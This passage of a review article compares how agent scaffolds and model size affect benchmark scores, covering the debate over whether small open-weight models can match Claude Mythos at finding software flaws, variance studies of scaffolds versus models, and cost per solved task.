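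On GAIA, tools added 13 points to the 8B model's score, and dividing the work among a team added only about one more. Żywot and colleagues also tested teams led by the 32B model. With reasoning on throughout, those teams scored between 21.2 and 23.6, depending on the size of the helpers, while an all-8B team scored 24.8. So even with the same reasoning setting, the 32B model had no clear advantage as leader on this benchmark. All of these scores are low compared with the 89% that *AgentOrchestra* (2025) reports for another multi-agent system on GAIA's test set.

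The planner's reasoning mattered much more than the helpers' size. With an 8B planner that could reason, the system scored 23.0 on GAIA with 1.7B helpers and 23.6 with 32B helpers. When neither the planner nor the helpers could reason, it scored 12.7 with 8B helpers and 7.9 with 1.7B helpers. A very small model seems able to do a narrow job well enough if the planner gives it the right one.

### The minimum ability a scaffold requires

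In the data-engineering tests, the threshold for Qwen3.5 lies between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The workspace added 7 points to the one-reply score below that threshold and 65 points just above it.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine which side of the threshold a model is on. Llama 3.1 8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3.5 4B, but it did worse with the workspace than without it. It could operate the tools, since it submitted files in 66 of 75 attempts, but nearly all the files were wrong. An agent therefore needs at least to make valid tool calls, which Qwen3.5 2B often couldn't do, and to recognise from the results that its work is wrong and improve it, which Llama 3.1 8B mostly couldn't do. Both abilities depend on training as well as size.

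The threshold also depends on the scaffold. On Wang and Huang's 18 tasks, Qwen3.5 2B earned 77.9% of the credit in Mingbird and 24% or less in the other three scaffolds. In the data-engineering workspace, it scored 10.7%. Mingbird's checks and repairs probably explain part of the gap between 77.9% and 10.7%, because the workspace did little more than run commands and stop attempts that were making no progress. But the tasks and grading also differed, and it is much easier to earn partial credit for producing a file than to pass a test that requires fully correct data. Running Qwen3.5 2B in Mingbird on the data-engineering tasks would show how far a scaffold can lower the threshold.

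Some scaffold features require a minimum level of ability from the model. Mingbird can hand parts of a job to separate calls, but only if the model writes a plan with at least four open items. Gemma 4 E2B wrote short, general plans, so the feature never started in the six runs meant to test it. Another feature shortens long outputs and tells the model to save the full version to a file and search it. Gemma 4 E2B did so in one test and found what it needed, but in another it skipped this step and made up three error lines, which cut its score from 100 to 35. Gemma 3 12B's loss in SWIFT's MATH workflow may be a similar case, in which the added structure required something the model did badly.

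On long tasks, a model has to do more of the planning itself. That may be why Qwen3-8B gained from its three roles on AppWorld's easiest tasks, but its 16-bit version completed none of the harder ones.

Models can fix their mistakes more easily when they get feedback. None of the eight 4-bit Qwen models that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested could convert place records into a table in a single plain reply. In the workspace, where they could run their converter and inspect the table, they passed 35 of 40 attempts at this data-engineering task. Another task was to write a query for Wikidata, an online database. The models had no network access, so they couldn't run the query to find out whether they had left out a required field, and they failed 26 of 40 attempts. Greater size didn't make up for the missing feedback, as the six models with 9 billion parameters or more passed only 14 of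 their 30 attempts at the query.

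## Small models and the software flaws found by Claude Mythos

An agent that looks for security flaws needs feedback just as much, and has far more text to search, since a flaw may be a few lines among millions. Unless the agent can run the program and make it fail, it can't be sure whether suspicious code is a real flaw.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a proprietary frontier model, and restricted it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. The security company AISLE soon replied that much cheaper models, some of them small and open-weight, could recognise the same flaws. The dispute that followed was largely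 about what a model must do to count as matching Mythos.

Mythos itself worked in a simple scaffold. It first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies each focused on one file and could run the program to check for suspected flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

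### Eight models and one function

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes AISLE's test. The company took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, one in each of the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. It extracted the relevant code and sent it to eight cheaper models, each in a single call without tools. The prompts also included some context, such as which data came from the network, and sometimes a hint about what behaviour to consider.

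All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, one of Anthropic's main examples, and named the specific mistake. The table shows how the six open-weight models did on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, where AISLE graded their answers from A to F, and on a later test with the repaired FreeBSD function.

| Model | Size | OpenBSD flaw | Repaired code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | small (3.6B active) | C | 3 of 3 runs |
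| Gemma 4 31B | small | B+ | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | small | F | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | large (5.1B active) | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | large | B− | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | large | A− | 3 of 3 |

Only gpt-oss-120b explained the OpenBSD flaw in full. None of the three small models did, and Qwen3 32B declared the code safe.

Fort argues from these results that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Finding flaws includes choosing code to inspect, spotting mistakes, discarding false alarms and writing repairs. If cheap models can do much of the spotting, a defender can have them read all the code instead of relying on an expensive model to look in the right places. The best model also changes from task to task. For example, gpt-oss-20b passed an easy exercise with harmless code that looks dangerous, but gpt-oss-120b failed it.

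AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also has relevant experience, having used a range of models to find over 180 externally confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects. Fort calls the scores an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, and does not claim that they could find the flaws from scratch.

### The repaired function

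A program that calls every function faulty would also get eight out of eight. Chase Brower, a critic, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version and added the results to its post on April 9. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but also the repaired version in 12 of 18.

The smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, gave the same verdict every time, so its verdict didn't indicate whether the function was faulty. This test is unusually hard because the repaired code closely resembles the faulty code, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be much lower. But nearly all the functions in a large project are sound, so even a low rate can produce enough false alarms to make the real flaws hard to find, as with a lenient judge of proofs.

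Fort accepts that the test is fair, and says false alarms are why a system needs a separate stage to check findings. That is reasonable, but the first experiment had no such stage, so AISLE still had to show that one would work with small models.

### What handing over the passage adds

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measures the effect of choosing in advance which code a model sees. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file or just the function containing the flaw, with eight runs of each. The models were the proprietary Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two that Semgrep classifies as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

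Given the whole file, the models reported the FreeBSD flaw as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs and the OpenBSD flaw in 1 of 40. Given only the function, the three proprietary models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified at least part of the flaw in all 16 runs but fully explained it in only one, and Gemini missed it in every run.

Much of the small models' success therefore came from narrowing the search. In Semgrep's own FreeBSD results, a plain prompt and the right function were enough to find the flaw, which contradicts its stronger conclusion that models need "extremely revealing hints".

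David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, along with tools for reading code and a second stage to check findings. In 18 attempts each, GPT-5.5 found the target flaw five times, a Claude model once and the large open-weight Kimi K2 never. Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD flaw in every AISLE run with the isolated function, but missed it in all three attempts with whole files. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list appears to belong to Opus 4 from May 2025, so its score may be a poor guide to newer Claude models.

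A scaffold can do some of this narrowing automatically. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided a file into parts, and a separate agent examined each part. Opus 4.6 found both flaws in all three runs, although it never reported either as its main finding in Semgrep's whole-file test. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw. This is good evidence for AISLE's view of scaffolds, but not for small models. People still chose the files, and Vidoc, another security vendor, gives no count of false alarms from the other parts.

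The most favourable result for a small model comes from *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things". It tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had found, giving them the name of the file but no other hint. A small open-weight version of Gemma 4 found four of the nine without a false alarm, the same result as GPT-5.5. However, most models had one run per flaw, while Gemma got extra attempts because its server kept crashing.

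These tests are also biased towards Mythos, because they use flaws that Mythos is known to have found. Nobody has published how often Mythos would find each flaw in a single run. If it needed hundreds of attempts to find some of them, four out of nine could be a respectable score.

### Small models in AISLE's scanner

AISLE then built the missing stages. In *System Over Model*, Fort presents a simple scanner that takes one file at a time. One call describes what the file does and where outside data enters. A second call looks for flaws. Several further rounds then try to reject each finding, and these can search the rest of the project.

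On the complete 1,653-line FreeBSD file, the scanner produced fewer false alarms but missed the flaw more often. Across the three open-weight models run in both tests (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-120b), detections fell from nine in nine runs to six, and false alarms on the repaired code fell from four in nine to one. In the same scanner, GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes, and the small gpt-oss-20b missed the flaw once. These results are close, but three runs per model are weak evidence of equality. The false-alarm count also covers only repeat reports of the known flaw, not other false reports about the file.

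AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano. The scan produced hundreds of findings. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from coding assistants, and several were real and previously unknown flaws. All of its scans and tests cost under $100 in total. A cheap model can therefore help find new flaws in a huge code base without anyone picking which file to check. However, GPT-5.4-nano is proprietary and its size is unpublished, so this part of AISLE's evidence isn't about open-weight models.

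clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the scanner with two small open-weight models on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contains the flagship flaw. Both models missed it at first. Gemma 4 31B wrongly dismissed it during the scan, while gpt-oss-20b found it but gave inconsistent verdicts when checking it. Repeating the relevant stage helped a lot. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 checks.

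False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flagship flaw. clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code. This stage cut the list to 5, and in a separate test it kept the flagship flaw five times out of five.

This is the best support for AISLE's argument about small models, since the system improved while the model stayed the same. But clearbluejar, who teaches a paid course on these methods, knew which flaw to look for and chose the 50 files accordingly. *AgenticVulHunter* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in security code review, where the small open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 18.4% in a new scaffold and 11.8% in an earlier one. Neither experiment shows how much a frontier model would gain from the same changes.

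### Searching whole code bases

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models as agents on entire projects. The agents received a description of a known flaw but not its location, and could read the code but not run it. To succeed, they had to identify, to within five lines, both where an attacker gets in and where the damage happens.

On the 31 hardest cases, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters found no flaws. The 27-billion-parameter version found four, or 12.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best result of the large open-weight models, finding seven in the OpenHands scaffold. In Claude Code, the scaffold the Qwen models used, it found three, and two other large models found four each. So the 27B model did about as well as the large ones in the same scaffold, although all of them did badly. Ji and colleagues did not test any proprietary models.

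Two later comparisons include Mythos, but their open-weight models are all large. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 in the same scaffold on three projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential flaws. Mythos found the most, but only one flaw was found by all three models, and 100 were found by only one model. GLM-5.3 was the worst at judging which flaws an attacker could really use, but it found some that Mythos missed, so a model can be a useful addition to Mythos without matching it.

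Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers 144 known flaws of one type. GLM 5.2 found 16.0% of them and Mythos 13.9%, and GLM's reports were also slightly more accurate. But Mythos ran in an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw, GLM had a plain prompt, and Semgrep graded them by different methods. Given those differences, a gap of about three flaws is weak evidence that GLM is better at this task.

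### What Mythos added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. In AISLE's experiments, models discussed how an attack might work but were not tested on building one.

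The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose after the release, reaching 262% above the 2025 level in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so more searching could explain much of the increase. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage here is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. If so, the small models did well in AISLE's first test at the part of the job where Mythos's lead was least certain. They did worse on the repaired function, where its lead was probably larger.

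Mythos's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, outside firms reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate flaws and confirmed 90.8% of those. Anthropic says it sends the most severe findings for review first, so the 1,900 are probably not a random sample. Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported a false-alarm rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos and two other frontier models. That rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems.

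AISLE has since reported that its full product found six flaws in the widely used program curl days after curl's lead developer wrote that Mythos could find no more (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). This supports the claim that the system matters, but it isn't evidence that small models are enough, because the product combines proprietary models with fine-tuned open ones (Axios, *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*). Echo's results also suggest that a second search with different models will often find something new, whichever system goes first.

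### The cells that nobody filled

The four-way comparison covers small models and Mythos, each with and without a scaffold. AISLE tested small models without a scaffold on isolated functions, and both AISLE and clearbluejar tested small models with a scaffold on whole files. Those tests did not include Mythos. Nobody gave it the isolated functions or ran it in AISLE's scanner.

There are also no results for a small open-weight model searching a whole operating system, with or without a scaffold, since Anthropic used Mythos and AISLE used GPT-5.4-nano. Echo ran Mythos and an open-weight model in the same scaffold, but the open-weight model was large and neither model was tested without the scaffold.

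Mythos Preview was available by invitation only in April, which may be why AISLE left it out. Echo's study shows that an outside company can now run a Mythos model in its own scaffold. A useful next test would be to run Mythos 5.1 and gpt-oss-20b in AISLE's scanner, on code that neither has searched before, and count the real flaws and false alarms from each.

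## How much of a score comes from the scaffold and how much from the model

Several research groups have avoided gaps like those in the Mythos comparison by running each of their models in several scaffolds. Their results seem at first to conflict. Scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did in one analysis, but 0.3% of it in another.

### What a share of variance means

Suppose model A scores 40 in a plain scaffold and 50 in a better one, while model B scores 60 and 70 in the same two scaffolds. The four scores average 55, and their variance is the average squared distance from 55. Model A averages 45 and model B 65, so each is 10 points from the overall average. The scaffolds average 50 and 60, so each is 5 points from it. Squaring these distances gives 100 for the models and 25 for the scaffolds, so the models account for 80% of the variance and the scaffolds for 20%.

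Adding model C, which scores 0 with the worse scaffold and 10 with the better one, lowers the scaffolds' share of the variance from 20% to 4%. The better scaffold still adds 10 points to every model, but the models now differ much more. A share of variance therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared, and it isn't the percentage of a model's score that the scaffold produced.

The scaffolds' share of the variance can be zero even when the choice of scaffold changes every model's score. If switching to the second scaffold raises model A from 40 to 50 but lowers model B from 70 to 60, both scaffolds average 55. The ten-point changes then count as interaction, the part of the variance that comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold.

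*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in five general-purpose scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Eleven of the models ran in all five scaffolds, with average scores from 19% to 63%. Across these eleven, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variance in scores and the scaffold for 0.36%. Among the five best models alone, the model accounted for 65.6% and the scaffold for 16.5%.

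The three best models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged within 1.1 points of each other. Applying the same formula to their published scores gives about 2% for the model, 55% for the scaffold and 43% for the interaction. The scaffolds are the same in all three calculations.

Still, none of the five scaffolds brought an open-weight model level with the four leading models, each of which scored above 53% even in its worst scaffold. The best open-weight result was 43.8%, for the large DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code. The test included no small open-weight models, which Koc and colleagues leave to a follow-up study.

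### Where scaffolds made a large difference

The scaffold's largest reported effects are on cost. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one sometimes made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so the best switches cut costs by as much as roughly two years of progress in models.

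Gundlach and colleagues' finding that scaffolds explain more variance than models is about accuracy at a given cost. The regression first accounts for cost and benchmark, then adds either the models or the scaffolds. Better models tend to cost more, so adjusting for cost probably removes some of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, and they warn that some may fit their benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere.

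In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the same leaderboard without adjusting for cost. They put the probability that models vary more than scaffolds at about 50%, so the data didn't favour either side.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports an experiment with preregistered predictions. Starace ran five proprietary models on 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with reasoning mode off, and compared three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

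| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| For at least one model, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 10 points or more at Level 1 | Confirmed, with 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stronger models depend less on the scaffold | Rejected; the largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 at Level 2 |
| The three-role scaffold beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Mostly held for the Claude models; no clear Level 2 advantage for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro |
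| Planning first helps most on questions with attached files | Rejected; one of ten comparisons agreed, and it disappeared after Starace excluded runs with a technical fault |

The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault involving Anthropic's service, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong. ReAct also had different tools, with a browser instead of web search and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and Opus gained about equally from both, so the tools could explain much of its improvement. Haiku's results are better evidence that structure matters, because it scored only 23% at Level 1 when it had to plan first, clearly below its score in the three-role scaffold with the same tools.

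Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for scaffolds in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard (the proprietary GPT-5.4 and the large open-weight Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1) and built three deliberately different scaffolds. The plainest never retried a failed step or compressed the history, while the fullest checked every step and could return to an earlier state. On 100 bug-fixing tasks, the fullest scaffold beat the plainest by 8.5 to 13 points, depending on the model, while models in the same scaffold differed by at most 5 points.

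On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. A high ratio is unsurprising when researchers choose similar models and different scaffolds. The paper limits its claim to long tasks and similarly strong models, and does not present 7.8 as a general figure.

### Where scaffolds made little difference

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, and the model explained 2.7%. The scaffold's small share doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter, because the model's share was also small and the choice of model matters.

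Both figures are low because the calculation uses individual outcomes, each either solved or failed. Some tasks are harder than others for every model, which accounts for 32% of the variance. Another 65% is variation between individual runs that the averages don't explain. The rest is differences between average scores, of which the model accounts for about 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%.

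There was also little room for a scaffold to help. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95% and 98% of the tasks in every scaffold. The third model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% in a scaffold called Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models, most of them small, on 107 medical tasks in five scaffolds. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

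These averages hide large differences between types of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold alone accounted for 25%. The large gpt-oss-120b answered 36% of these questions correctly in the ZeroClaw scaffold and 80% in Claude Code. Much of the variation arose because some runs produced no answer. On the retrieval and calculation tasks, the share of questions a model answered varied by up to 54 points between scaffolds, but on questions it answered in all five scaffolds, its score usually varied by only 2 to 6 points.

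Two other studies also found that the model mattered more than the scaffold. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, each scaffold changed scores by less than one point on average, while the nine models' average scores spanned 27 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the range of scores across eight models was 5.2 times the range across four scaffolds.

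### Why both sets of results can be right

The table excludes variation between tasks and between repeated runs to put several of these results on the same scale. Some of the shares come from applying the same formula to published scores. The interaction column still includes some chance variation, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Study and models | Range of model averages | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
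|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, 11 models | 44 points | 96% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Koc and colleagues, best 5 | 15 points | 66% | 17% | 18% |
| Dan and colleagues, 3 models | 9 points | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang, Zhao and Ding, 5 models | varies by task type | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 3 models | 2 points | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Koc and colleagues, best 3 | 1 point | 2% | 55% | 43% |

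When models are nearly equal, the scaffold accounts for most of the remaining difference in scores. Someone choosing between two leading models may therefore gain more from trying another scaffold than from switching models, but the model should matter much more when the choice is between a small model and a frontier one.

The scaffolds in ShellBench are all mature, general-purpose products, so their average scores were likely to be similar. None of these studies includes a scaffold with a proof checker or a search algorithm written for the task. A small share for general-purpose scaffolds is therefore weak evidence of how much a specialised one can add.

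A scaffold's total effect can also be small because some components raise the score while others lower it. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for coding agents, and tested the agents on rebuilding whole programs. Better file tools raised the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.6 and 3.5 points, but compressing the history lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9.

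Wang, Zhao and Ding found that compression had the opposite effect on browser tasks. When they switched it off, the success rate of the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 44% to about 5%. They had limited each request to about 65,000 tokens, and without compression most histories exceeded that limit. Because compression discards details, it is worth using only if the history would otherwise not fit.

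### When a change of scaffold changes the ranking

A small model can outscore a larger one in one scaffold and lose to it in another, so comparing them in only one scaffold can be misleading. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three larger models in four scaffolds. On 45 bug-fixing tasks, Qwen beat the much larger Kimi K2.7 by 27% to 11% in Codex but lost by 22% to 49% in OpenCode.

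Kimi's low score in Codex probably reflects a poor match between model and scaffold rather than weak programming skill. On a test of office work spread over several simulated days, Kimi scored 12% in both Codex and Pi but 70% in OpenCode. Nearly all of the Codex and Pi runs ended normally, so a check for crashes would not have revealed the problem.

Even with its best scaffold on each of the six benchmarks, the small model, Qwen, scored 11 to 40 points below GPT-5.5, which ran only in Codex. One of the larger models, MiniMax M3, beat GPT-5.5 on a test of planning with long inputs, scoring 87% in Codex compared with 76% for GPT-5.5.

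Changing the scaffold can also reverse the order of the top models. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers can gain an advantage by training models inside their own scaffolds. The ShellBench results only partly support this. OpenAI's models did worst in Anthropic's Claude Code, but Astra did slightly better in Pi than in OpenAI's Codex, and Fable did best in Hermes, an independent scaffold.

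Some reversals are due to chance or to the grading rules. Three of the six that Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted depend on a difference of half a point, which is one run in 200. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But each pairing had 15 tasks, so a single task is worth almost 7 points. When Koc and colleagues dropped the grading requirements about naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth to first among the five scaffolds.

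Hardy and colleagues estimated how far such problems affect the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the ranking would largely hold under new test conditions. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For models alone, whose ranking should also hold when the scaffold changes, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the values for models by at most about 0.10, because most benchmarks had only two scaffolds. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems reliably without establishing which model is better.

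### Do weaker models gain more?

If weaker models generally gained more from scaffolds, scaffolds would tend to narrow the gap to the frontier. Some public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, fit this idea. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher with the OpenHands scaffold than with mini-SWE-agent, while its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 5.5 points higher.

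Compared with the minimal scaffold, OpenHands removed about 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and about 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Having less room to improve therefore only partly explains the newer model's smaller gain. These figures come from leaderboard entries rather than a controlled experiment, and both models come from one developer.

Hu and colleagues also ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 harder bug-fixing tasks. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points for Qwen3-Max to 2.7 for Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, the gain from OpenCode was small for the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, larger for later models, and only 0.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. R1 apparently made little use of what OpenCode offered. It made about 8 tool calls per task there, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, whereas DeepSeek-V3 made about 35. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weakness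 here was in working as an agent, not in size.

On more open-ended work, the stronger models gained more. Only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode when rebuilding a whole program. Qwen3.7-Max's score rose from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong models need less help with bug fixing because it follows a familiar routine, for which recent models may have been specifically trained.

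These results suggest that a scaffold helps most when a model can operate it but often fails at the task alone. A weaker model that can't operate the scaffold gains little or even scores lower, as Haiku did when it had to plan first. A stronger model gains less because it can already do more of the task alone. On harder tasks, the largest gains shift to stronger models, which would explain why Opus gained so much on GAIA's Level 2 questions.

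The same curve could reconcile several earlier findings. The data-engineering workspace helped a 4-billion-parameter model far more than a 2-billion-parameter one, and the minimal Lean agent also helped stronger models more. The theory-of-mind scaffolds, however, helped the weaker model more. But these findings came from different tasks and scaffolds. A proper test would run one scaffold with models from 2 billion parameters up to the frontier, on tasks that even the best models sometimes fail.

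### The earlier cases side by side

For specialised scaffolds, the evidence has to come from the individual cases in the earlier sections. The last column lists what each case would need for a full four-way comparison.

| Case | Weaker model | What checks the answer | Who splits the task | Extra computation | Missing or limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAKER, Tower of Hanoi | GPT-4.1 mini, proprietary, size unpublished | votes and format checks | the designers | several calls per move | a stronger model in the scaffold |
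| Cognitive tools, contest mathematics | Qwen2.5 32B, small; Llama 3.3 70B, large | the model, sometimes with Python | the model, with hand-written prompts | a few calls per problem | o1-preview with the tools; complete for GPT-4.1 |
| HOA, Lean proofs | Kimi K3, large | Lean and a model reviewer | the model, in fixed roles | repeated rounds, not equalised | complete, but the stronger model reached the maximum |
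| Goedel-Architect, Lean proofs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, large | Lean | the model | up to 16 rounds of revision | a frontier model in the scaffold |
| GenCluster, informatics olympiad | gpt-oss-120b, large | a tournament judged by the model | the contest's own subtasks | up to 5,000 programs per subtask | OpenAI's model in the scaffold |
| Nomos, Putnam | Nomos 1, small, specially trained | the model | nobody; it writes whole proofs | up to 32 parallel workers | any run without the scaffold; a frontier model in it |
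| Proof-repair loop, mathematics olympiad | SU-01, small, specially trained | the model | nobody; it writes whole proofs | repeated checks and corrections | single-attempt scores for the frontier models |
| Builder-written scaffolds, theory of mind | GPT-5.4-mini, proprietary, size unpublished | mostly format checks | a builder model, in advance | one build per set of tasks | GPT-5.4 in the same scaffolds |
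| DisCIPL, text with strict rules | Llama 3.2 1B, small | code | GPT-4o, for each request | parallel copies of each text | GPT-4o and o1 running the same programs |
| Workspace, data engineering | Qwen3.5 4B to 27B, small | the model, after running its code | the model | about 50 times as many tokens | complete, but the stronger model reached the maximum |
| AISLE's scanner, software flaws | gpt-oss-20b, small | repeated model reviews | the designers | several review rounds | Mythos, with and without the scanner |

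Only three of these cases have all four scores for an open-weight model that started behind. In HOA and the data-engineering workspace, the stronger model had no room to improve. In the cognitive-tools test, GPT-4.1 did have room to improve, and the open-weight models did not catch up with it.

The small models that came close to a frontier score had other advantages. Nomos 1 and SU-01 had special training, DisCIPL's follower had GPT-4o's program, and gpt-oss-20b searched a file already known to contain a flaw. The data-engineering models had none of these advantages, but their tasks were easy enough for the stronger model to solve without the workspace. HOA's Kimi K3 needed less outside help, but it is one of the largest open-weight models, and Lean could reject every invalid proof.

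In nearly every row, some of the gain may come from extra computation, since more calls also give the model more chances. The evidence that structure matters too is strongest for the two Lean workflows. Each beat a plainer scaffold that had at least comparable time or tokens, although for HOA that test used only GPT-5.6 Sol.

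## Cost and privacy

Extra calls take money and time, so a scaffold that helps a cheap model match a frontier model's score can still be the more expensive choice. Some people would use this setup anyway, because a model on their own machine can work with text that they can't or won't send to another company.

### Cost per solved task

A low price per token means little if the scaffold uses fifty times as many tokens. A more useful figure is

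cost per solved task = (calls × tokens per call × price per token + *B*/*N*) / success rate

Here *B* is the cost of building the scaffold and *N* is the number of tasks it handles over its lifetime. Dividing by the success rate spreads the cost of failed tasks over the solved ones. The formula leaves out the harm from unnoticed wrong answers, which can far exceed the cost of the tokens.

Providers charge different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. All three models are proprietary, so the example below is about cheap models rather than open-weight ones.

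Suppose that each call reads 4,000 tokens and writes 2,000. Fable 5.2 solves 90% of the tasks with one call each, while the two GPT models need 50 calls per task and solve 80%. Ignoring the cost of building the scaffold, the results are:

| Model | Calls | Cost per call | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 11.2 cents | 11.2 cents | 12.4 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50 | 2.8 cents | $1.40 | $1.75 |
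| GPT-6 Luna | 50 | 0.14 cents | 7.0 cents | 8.8 cents |

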